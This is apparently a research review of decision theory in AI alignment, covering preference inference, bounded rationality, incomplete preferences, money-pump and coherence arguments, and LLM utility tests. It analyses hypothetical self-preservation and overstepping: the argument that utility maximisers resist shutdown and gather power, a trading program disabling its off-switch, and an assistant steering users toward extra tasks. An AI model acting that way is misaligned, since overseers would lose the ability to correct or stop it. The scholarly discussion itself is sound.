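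The 2020 example of runaway cars is a good test of the proposal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used it to warn that, however many obvious terms designers add to a reward, a powerful enough optimiser will find something they missed. Held-out requirements would expose the problem if even one requirement mentioned passengers, and a generator with information about what cars are for would very probably include one. The chatbot that makes people happier by making them less intelligent is a harder case, because someone would first have to think of measuring intelligence.

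## The case for models from cognitive science

Anyone who writes requirements or a utility function for an AI has to know what people want. A common way to find out is to infer people's preferences from their choices, which requires an accurate account of how preferences lead to choices. Critics who draw on cognitive science think expected utility theory describes people poorly, and some also think it is a poor standard for the AI.

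Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the broadest case. They call most alignment research "preferentist", because it takes preferences as the basic facts about what people value, and they dispute four assumptions behind it:

1. People act, at least approximately, so as to maximise a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
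3. An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four much-cited papers, and kept the 94 that focused on aligning AI with values. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

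The choice of starting papers makes these results more likely, because those papers include the best-known work on training AI from human preferences, and researchers who build on that work will naturally use preferences and rewards. Smart and colleagues agree that this makes the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. Some of their other findings are shaky. For example, they report that 53% of the papers treated values as unchanging, but pairs of readers agreed on this question only 51% of the time, compared with about 85% for preferences and utility maximisation.

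### Noisy choices

Everyone makes mistakes, so researchers who infer preferences from behaviour don't assume that every choice is the best one. Their usual model is noisy-rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are more probable:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Developers use the same formula to train reward models on people's comparisons of AI answers.

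Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. This fits β = 1 and a difference in value of 1, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73, but it fits β = 2 and a difference of 0.5 equally well. How often the person chooses tea depends only on the product of the two numbers, so observing more of these choices won't separate them. For a single person with a fixed β this does little harm, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But people choose more carefully on some occasions than on others. If the same person also chooses one job offer over another 73% of the time, an AI can't tell whether the choice of job matters as little to them as the choice of drink or whether they were too tired to think about it.

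*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes another possibility, that the difference between the options is too small for the person to discern. It may then be better to treat the options as incomparable than to infer a weak preference from the split.

A more serious problem is that many human errors are systematic. Consider a man who wants to save money but gives in to temptation every payday. Suppose an observer uses the noisy-rational model with β = 1 to judge whether the man prefers saving by a margin of 1 or prefers spending by the same margin. Each lapse favours the spending hypothesis by a factor of e, so ten lapses in a row favour it by a factor of about 22,000. The observer will become almost certain that the man prefers spending, even though he wants to save.

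### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

An observer who assumes nothing about people's errors cannot learn both those errors and people's goals from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

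Imagine a weak chess player who loses most of her games. A sensible observer would say that she wants to win and plans badly. But three other accounts fit her moves perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and would make these moves whatever she wanted.
- She wants to make exactly these moves, and succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and fails every time.

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. Any account that fits has to generate the player's behaviour, and the three strange ones need hardly any more code than that. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds almost nothing to an account's length. If "she wants to win and plans badly"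 fits, so does an account in which she wants to lose and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, equally badly.

They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the strange ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to specify how strong the effect was and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

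An AI that made no assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong could do great harm. Whatever it did, its regret under some reward function consistent with the evidence would be at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions of one kind or the other to infer people's goals. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

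### Planning with limited resources

Cognitive science offers one such assumption. According to the theory of resource rationality, minds make the best use of limited time, memory and computation. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths argue that this theory can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. Habits, for example, let people act without planning when time is short. In *Beyond Preferences*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend the theory as a source of hypotheses about human error. Without the theory, an AI would need a list of known biases, which might leave out important ones.

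They suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. It rules out the chess player who always fails on purpose, because nobody makes good use of limited thought by working against her own goals. But it doesn't rule out a player who wants to make exactly the moves she makes, since she is perfectly rational. The observer therefore also has to limit which goals count as plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann thought the theory would be extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that explaining biases as optimal for our ancestors' environment would wrongly equate human goals with those of evolution.

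Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, tested a model of this kind, in which a person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget of effort runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. An observer who sees the first few moves can work out which goals and partial plans would probably have led to them.

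The main test was a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. Eight people watched ten runs, six of them with detours or failures, and judged at intervals which gem the player was after. The bounded-planning model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rational model. In one run, the player picked up a key, went on, then turned back for a second key that only the blue gem required. At that point, both the people and the bounded-planning model switched to the blue gem. The noisy-rational model continued to favour the yellow gem, because it treats turning back as a fairly likely slip. In another run, the player wasted a key and could no longer reach the blue gem, but the bounded-planning model still identified it as the goal.

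Because agreement with eight people does not show that a model is accurate, the team also tested the models on computer-generated runs whose goals they knew. Halfway through a run, the bounded-planning model ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. The noisy-rational model did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because it has to work out the best action in every state in advance and could not finish the calculation. A version of it given the players' full routes beforehand scored 60% at the halfway point and 80% at three-quarters, when the bounded-planning model was still at 74%. The bounded-planning model's advantage therefore comes partly from needing less computation. The comparison also favours that model because it generated all the imperfect runs. But it also did well on runs by five human players, scoring 79% at the three-quarter point.

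*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) explains more precisely what the noisy-rational model leaves out. Suppose a traveller in a maze goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is no longer than before but harder to work out, and she goes to the blue star. The noisy-rational model can't explain the change because it doesn't account for how hard a route is to find. If an assistant knew how far ahead she could plan, it could give her a hint instead of concluding that she now prefers blue.

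Jacob and colleagues estimate each person's planning budget together with their goals. In a test on simulated travellers who planned exactly as the method assumes, it predicted 44% of next moves, against 20% for the noisy-rational model. On real data from chess games and from a game in which people describe colours to each other, it did at least as well as the noisy-rational model. More skilled players also had larger estimated budgets.

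### How much of expected utility remains

Under resource rationality, the agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility function includes the cost of thinking, as Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, gives a formula in which the agent weighs expected utility against an information cost, which measures how far deliberation moves the agent's choice probabilities from where they started.

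Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to choose either of two options, which are worth 1 and 0, and gives utility and cost equal weight. If it doesn't think at all, it gets 0.5 on average. If it thinks until it is sure to choose the better option, it gets 1 minus a cost of 0.69, which leaves 0.31. It does best by stopping when it has a 73% chance of choosing the better option, which leaves 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. This is the same 73/27 split as before, and in general the best policy under this cost follows the noisy-rational formula. Choices that look random can therefore result from using costly thought well. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Bhui, Lai and Gershman review research that explains people's inconsistent choices in this way, as well as their tendency to repeat earlier ones.

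Kosoy replies similarly to arguments from human irrationality, attributing most of this irrationality to limited resources and noise. If she is right, people may still have utility functions for an AI to learn, and models of bounded planning are a way to learn them.

Another reply is that decision theory is a benchmark and was never meant to describe people. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, points out that researchers need some standard to identify departures from good decision-making. If they don't know the right utility function, they can try several and see how the results differ. She adds that critics who evaluate decisions without stating an objective still rely on one. A commenter on her post had helped schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia, where someone called his model worthless because nobody could measure the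 salmon population. He agreed that his estimates were highly uncertain, but replied that his critic was making even more guesses without a model.

This is a good defence of using the theory to judge how well people decide. It is a weaker defence of using it in an AI that infers what people want from what they do, because such an AI needs an accurate description of how people choose.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

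Even a perfect model of human error would leave open whether a utility function can represent what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous one without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, an extra hundred dollars for moving would decide the choice, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number and so must rank one above the other or rank them equally.

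Reward functions that add up a score for each moment also can't reflect whether an action keeps a promise unless the description of that moment includes the promise, because keeping a promise depends on what someone said earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct standards, weighs these standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. Preferences result from this process and may be incomplete. An AI that knows only that a reader preferred one research paper to another can't tell whether the reason was its novelty or its clarity, so it has little basis for predicting what the reader will think of the next one. The researchers suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of concepts such as novelty within a more structured model of human reasoning.

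Smart and colleagues propose drawing on anthropology, which treats values as part of the life of a particular community. They criticise even recent work on plural values for staying within the economists' framework. But they describe their alternative only briefly, and an engineer could not yet build anything from it.

### A standard for the AI?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the second assumption. They argue that an agent can be rational without meeting the axioms of expected utility theory, and that for many utility functions no agent could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time. Expected utility theory also provides no guidance on which preferences are acceptable.

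Economists have a related doubt, which goes back to Leonard Savage. As Naudé recounts, Savage thought the theory applied to "small worlds" and was less useful in large ones. He explained the difference with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, where an agent can consider every possible outcome in advance. In a large world, the agent sometimes has to cross a bridge when it comes to it, because it could not have foreseen what it would find.

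Naudé concluded in 2023 that AI built on expected utility was confined to small worlds, such as those of search engines and chatbots, so worries about its alignment might be less urgent. This conclusion applied only to the narrow systems of the time. For general-purpose agents, Savage's point is a reason for concern, because expected utility theory is least reliable where such agents will meet surprises. Kosoy's partial hypotheses are an attempt to address this problem without giving up utility.

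Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI systems that behave like tools, with preferences that are complete only within a task. Giving such a system a separate reward function for each task isn't enough. Suppose an assistant can earn 10 points for planning a holiday and 4 for completing a tax return. If it tries to maximise its total, it has a reason to talk its user into another holiday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should have no preference between outcomes that involve different sequences of tasks. It would still do each task as well as it could, but it would have no reliable tendency to influence which tasks it got. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into AI systems at scale.

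### Serving one person, and serving many

An AI that aims to satisfy a person's preferences has to deal with changes in them. If they change because the person learns something, the AI can aim for what a better-informed person would want. But people also become addicted, adapt to oppression or deliberately take up a new way of life. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI has no obvious way to choose between them. If it serves whatever the person wants now, it may end up manipulating those wants.

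Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with the norms of its role. A general-purpose assistant would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and may refuse to harm others. They think current training is already closer to this than developers' talk of preferences suggests. Raters usually judge whether an AI's answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it would improve their own lives. Preferences and reward functions can still work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost.

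The theoretical case for combining many people's preferences rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the AI and all the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility and have the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people with incomplete preferences have no utility functions to add up.

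Developers pool ratings from many people, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. A would have won if C had not been an option, so the result depends on whether raters are shown an answer that none of them ranks first.

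Adding up ratings can also be unfair. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, for instance, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. When judging harm, developers could give more weight to the people most at risk. In the long run, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on.

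Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied people's own descriptions of what they want and found open disagreement about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be. Nearly everyone seems to favour truthfulness, but people had conflicting ideas of what it means. Two raters who both reward truthful answers may therefore be rewarding different things, which is a reason not to add up their ratings. These conflicting ideas are also a difficulty for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because people can agree that an assistant should be truthful and still disagree about what it should do.

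## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. But even if designers don't want an AI to satisfy them, it might end up doing so anyway. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument for this in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. In outline:

1. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone could exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
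2. A sufficiently capable AI will not be exploitable.
3. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore maximise expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is likely to gather power and resources, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals.

The argument has been influential partly because it needs no information about how the AI works or was trained. For the same reason, its conclusion depends heavily on each step being sound.

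### The dean's money pump

The usual illustration of the first step is a money pump, and one of the earliest dates from 1955. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean can offer a candidate one of three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by only $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

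She starts with the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 to exchange it for the assistant post, $20 to exchange that for the associate post, and $20 to exchange that for the full professorship. She is back where she started and $60 poorer. If the dean repeats the cycle ten times, she loses $600. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give the full professorship a higher number than the associate post, the associate post a higher number than the assistant post, and the assistant post a higher number than the full professorship.

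She can avoid this by looking ahead. If she knows that the dean will make only these three offers, she can see that she would accept the last one. Taking the associate post would therefore leave her with the full professorship and $60 poorer. She would rather stop at the assistant post, so she refuses the second exchange. She has paid $20, but for a job she prefers to the one she had.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works even on agents who look ahead. In one version, the dean tells the same candidate at the start that he will make up to three offers and will stop once she accepts one. The first offer is to keep the full professorship for $20, the second is the associate post, and the third is the assistant post. She reasons backwards. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers the assistant post to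 the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with the assistant post, so she would accept the associate post instead. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with the associate post, and she would rather have the full professorship minus $20. She pays, although she could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

An older money pump of this kind worked only if the agent kept trusting its own future rationality even after an irrational choice, but the newer one does not need that assumption. The first step of the argument is therefore sound for agents with circular preferences.

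### What the theorems leave out

Avoiding circular preferences is only a small part of what expected utility theory requires. People who argue that a capable agent must maximise expected utility often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that breaking any of the theory's axioms leads to a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Critics have examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this.

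The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with a utility function. Neither it nor Savage's theorem concerns losses. The Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument. It shows that a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument has to establish.

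One reader replied that coherence theorems do exist and constructed one as an example. Suppose an agent can put a price on moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can make money by leading it round in a circle. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it will not pay to move from the third back to the first, because the three moves would otherwise form a money pump. However, this theorem excludes only circular preferences, and it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. The reader accepted both points but thought it unreasonable to expect a plain English summary to list every assumption.

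Gustafsson offers a separate money-pump argument for each axiom and doesn't claim to have a theorem. He assumes completeness in arguing for transitivity, completeness and transitivity in arguing for independence, and all three in arguing for continuity.

For continuity, he finds only something that is almost a money pump. Suppose an agent considers some outcome so bad that it would accept no chance of it, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the outcome, and also to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. The second payment may seem excessive, but it does remove a risk, so the agent has not suffered a certain loss. In *Summary*, Harris explains a paper on the argument by the philosopher Adam Bales, who calls such agents quasi-exploitable. Bales sees no particularly strong reason to expect that AI will avoid being quasi-exploitable. For example, an AI built to promote wellbeing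 might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

### The egg and the album

The rest of Gustafsson's defence of expected utility therefore depends on completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country or move to a prosperous one may do neither, since a small bonus doesn't settle the choice. In a simpler case, someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album still can't choose when a dollar is added to the egg, so they aren't indifferent.

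The small-improvement argument uses a small bonus to reveal a gap in an agent's preferences. Some have thought that such gaps threaten the possibility of rational choice. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly when these arguments reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and might do so only if the preferences were complete after all.

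A gap in an agent's preferences can expose it to loss. Suppose the agent prefers the egg to the same egg minus a dollar, but ranks neither against the album. It could swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up a dollar worse off than if it had kept the egg.

Unlike the dean's candidate, this agent doesn't have to lose money, because its preferences allow it to refuse either swap. It can always avoid the loss in cases like this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

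The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that it knows the offers in advance, looks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse still. The rule would then conflict with the agent's preferences, since it forbids Y and the agent prefers Y to Z. But an agent that looks ahead would have kept X, because it would have seen that turning X down left only worse options.

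### Should an agent care what it turned down?

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent has no reason to follow such a rule. By the second swap, the agent has already given up the egg. Its choice should depend only on the options still available, not on the earlier chance to keep the egg, and it has no preference between those options. It therefore cannot rule out taking the egg minus a dollar, so the sensible precaution is never to give up the egg.

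He then exploits this precaution. Suppose the agent has the egg and knows that it will get up to four offers, any of which ends the trading if accepted:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent again reasons backwards. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer. It would therefore accept the third, because refusing would risk paying a dollar for an album that it could have had for nothing, with no chance of anything it likes better. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and it has no preference between them, so it might pay the $2. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $2 instead of $1, again with no chance of anything better, so the agent pays $1 at once for an egg it already owns.

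Critics find the precaution strange because the agent pays to avoid a choice that it is free to make well. It can refuse all four offers and keep the egg, or take the album at the third, without going against any of its preferences. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He denies that rationality requires this, because an earlier decision is not in itself a reason to act.

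Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but the argument about AI depends on predicting how an AI will behave. An AI could stick to its plans because engineers built it that way or because training happened to favour doing so, whether or not rationality requires it. Gustafsson would have to show that an AI that remembers what it has turned down would do worse than one that forgets, but in his own examples the AI that remembers does better.

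### Choosing a plan in advance

The simple rule can fail when the agent does not know which offers it will get. Suppose a fair coin decides the offer. On heads, the agent chooses between the egg and the album minus a dollar. On tails, it chooses between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference in either case, so it might take the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg minus a dollar on tails. It then has an even chance of each item and loses a dollar either way. If it had made the opposite choices, it would have had the same chances and kept the dollar. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent has not turned anything down before the coin lands.

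To avoid this, the agent has to choose a plan for both outcomes before the toss. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a choice rule for agents that face a series of decisions under uncertainty. It proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow this rule without its own preferences forcing it into a loss through any series of trades. In a later paper in *Theory and Decision*, Petersen looks for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

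A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this gives up what makes incomplete preferences useful. Some researchers hope that an AI with no preference about whether people press its off-switch would leave the switch alone. But if the AI chooses a plan as soon as it starts, it might choose one in which nobody presses the switch, and from then on act as though it had complete preferences and wanted that outcome. Another reader suggested that an unexploitable agent with incomplete preferences would behave as if it picked a utility function at random at the start of each game, then maximised it until the game ended.

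The simple rule does not fill the gaps in an agent's preferences this completely. An agent that has swapped the egg for the album will refuse to swap back for the egg minus a dollar, but it may still swap back for the egg. An agent that had come to prefer the album would refuse both swaps. The objection is stronger when an agent commits to a whole plan, because someone who watched only one game might be unable to tell the agent from a utility maximiser. Even then, the threat of exploitation doesn't determine which plan the agent will choose, or whether it will choose the same one next time.

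### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

The second step is that a capable AI will not be exploitable. Companies and researchers will work hard to make AI competent, and a competent agent does not lose money for nothing. Bales doubts that this effort will be enough to remove every weakness.

He points out that company boards face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A clever enough supplier could in principle use this cycle to pump the board for money. Companies still vote, so either the danger must be small in practice or the benefits of voting must outweigh it.

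A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, controls the right goods and wants to exploit the agent. People usually exploit others in different ways, such as by knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against that. Effort spent making an AI's preferences consistent might be better spent teaching it finance. Always choosing as if maximising expected utility is also computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed model of the world, though the agent could approximate it.

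An AI with cyclic preferences may have a reason to keep them when it designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor would have to lose one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C instead. It would then spend resources on replacing C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what must be true for the threat of exploitation to lead an agent to correct its own preferences. The agent must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to make fixing the flaw a priority. The agent must also respond to the loss by wanting to become consistent, and be able to change its preferences. A very capable AI might or might not meet all these conditions.

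Bales settles on the weaker claim that development will push AI towards behaving like a utility maximiser, mostly in situations that it meets often and that carry a real risk of exploitation. This seems right. An AI that bargains with thousands of people a day will probably lose any circular preferences about prices, but it might keep odd preferences about things that never come up in a trade.

### Any behaviour maximises something

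Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the fourth step would not follow even if the first three were sound, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. His example is a robot that only twitches. The robot is harmless, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does, just as the weak chess player might want exactly the moves she makes.

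An apparent money pump can disappear in the same way. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted a few days in Paris. The dean's candidate might likewise enjoy changing jobs. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour, and may suppose that it wants anything at all, can never show that it breaks the axioms. We therefore cannot predict what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we also know something about its utility function.

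A defender of the theorems replied that this makes them sound emptier than they are. Once researchers know which resources matter to a system, they can use the theorems to make real predictions. For example, a bacterium looking for food has limited energy, so a biologist could use such a theorem to predict how it swims, and might find that the prediction is wrong. Shah agreed. He objected only to predicting danger from an AI's intelligence without any facts about what it values.

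In 2026 another critic used the same freedom to describe utility maximisers that would be useful as well as harmless. The critic called the kind that worries people "WorldSUM agents", short for "world-state utility maximisers". Their utility depends only on the state of the world as a whole, and they will do anything to improve it. But a utility function can also cover actions. For example, a trading program could earn a point for making the same trade as a purely profit-seeking program when that trade is legal, and for not trading when it is illegal. This program would maximise expected utility and obey the law. A utility function can also cover just a small part of the world. A chess engine plays far better than any human, but it considers only legal moves and never tries to hack its opponent's computer.

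Suppose the trading program adds up its points over the next thousand decisions and can do things other than trade. If it expects its owners to switch it off halfway through, it could give up one point now to disable the switch and gain about 500 later. It would then have the motive predicted in the fourth step, even though its utility function covers only its own actions. A program that counts only the points from its current decision would not have this motive, nor would one that can only submit trades.

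The critic admits that agents with such limits may be harder to train. A firm can measure its profit every day, but it may take years to find out whether a trade was legal. One crude method is to train an unrestricted agent and then train a second to imitate the first except where the first breaks the rules. This might double the cost of training. Careful companies might pay this for ordinary products, since customers don't want an agent that will do anything for profit, but companies racing to build superintelligence might not.

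### Is there a pressure towards goals?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks Shah's argument proves less than people suppose. It shows that no behaviour is impossible for a utility maximiser, but some behaviour could still be much more likely than the rest. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on what happens inside it as well as what it does.

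She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second car will probably move once the couple settles the argument. In the same way, an AI with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if someone could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

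Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and finally accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes he can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it really wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and has weighed these aims differently each time, it has a reason to weigh them consistently in future.

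Grace expects an agent that reforms itself in this way to end up close to where it started. If it used to value a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of purchases, or twitching. Because it no longer works against itself, it will pursue its original aims more effectively, and so look more goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet they still make inconsistent choices in Allais's lottery problem.

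Her argument applies only to agents that already have something like preferences about the world. An agent that starts with an aim such as making money will probably get better at making money, but there is no reason for a trading program that really values legality to lose that preference. The example of the agent with the egg and the album shows that gaps between preferences do not necessarily waste anything, so the pressure to remove them may be weak or absent.

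Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), suggests instead that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a utility maximiser. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move does better to ask what would help it win than to work through its code by hand. The twitching robot fails this test. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts it perfectly, while one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility would be far longer and no more accurate. Fernandez expects most systems that pass the test to seek computing power and try to survive, because a person with the same goal would do so.

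Shah was not convinced that passing the test is a sign of danger. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over. Fernandez partly answers this with another version of the test, based on the shortest program that predicts the system, which does not depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Another commenter argued that to find out whether a proposed AI passes the test, researchers would have to work out how it behaves and compare this with how various utility maximisers would behave. By then they could probably tell directly whether it would deceive them.

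### Kosoy's defence of expected utility

Kosoy defends expected utility without relying on exploitation arguments. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she treats the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage as evidence that expected utility is a useful model, since a few natural assumptions lead to such a specific mathematical object. She thinks attacking the assumptions one at a time misses the point, because nobody should expect conclusive proof that a model of rationality is philosophically correct.

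She gives more weight to what people have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning. She starts with plausible assumptions and sees whether they lead to a rich theory that explains things, connects with other knowledge and is useful in practice. Anyone who wants to replace expected utility should therefore offer something demonstrably better or identify a concrete problem it can't solve.

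She mentions several useful departures from the standard theory, including her own infra-Bayesianism and Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the best one. All of them arose from work on particular problems, and she says mathematicians can restate them all in terms of expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent, for instance, acts like a player in a game against an opponent who always makes the worst happen.

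This is a good reason for theorists to keep using expected utility, but it is not a prediction about AI. Engineers use the theory of ideal gases to design engines, though no real gas is ideal. The off-switch may also be the sort of concrete problem Kosoy asks for. Some researchers want to leave gaps in an AI's preferences because they have found it hard to write a utility function that makes an agent both useful and indifferent to being switched off. If agents with gaps prove easier to control, that will be a better objection to completeness than the egg and album examples.

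### The step that survives

The money pump against circular preferences is the strongest part of the argument. A capable AI with such preferences will probably lose them, or learn to avoid the trades that exploit them, if it trades with people who can spot them. But it need not become an expected utility maximiser, because it can leave some options unranked and still be safe from exploitation. Even an AI that does maximise expected utility need not be dangerous, since it may care only about its next chess move.

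An AI that wants to change the world over many years, and is good at it, would be dangerous whether or not its preferences were complete. An agent that can't choose between two ambitious plans might still want more resources for either one. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI with such goals, but that these reasons do not come from coherence theorems. They depend on what developers reward during training and what the AI learns from it.

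## Do today's AI models behave like utility maximisers?

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests of how closely large language models resemble utility maximisers, and the results seem to conflict. In some tests, a utility function predicted nearly all of a model's choices. In others, the preferences behind those choices made no difference to the model's work, or its mistakes followed no consistent pattern. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate three questions: whether a model's choices are orderly, whether its preferences affect what it does elsewhere, and whether its errors are systematic. For example, a model's rankings of outcomes could be perfectly consistent when someone asks for them, yet have no effect on its other work.

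### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known evidence for orderly choices comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote roughly 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models, which had to answer A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

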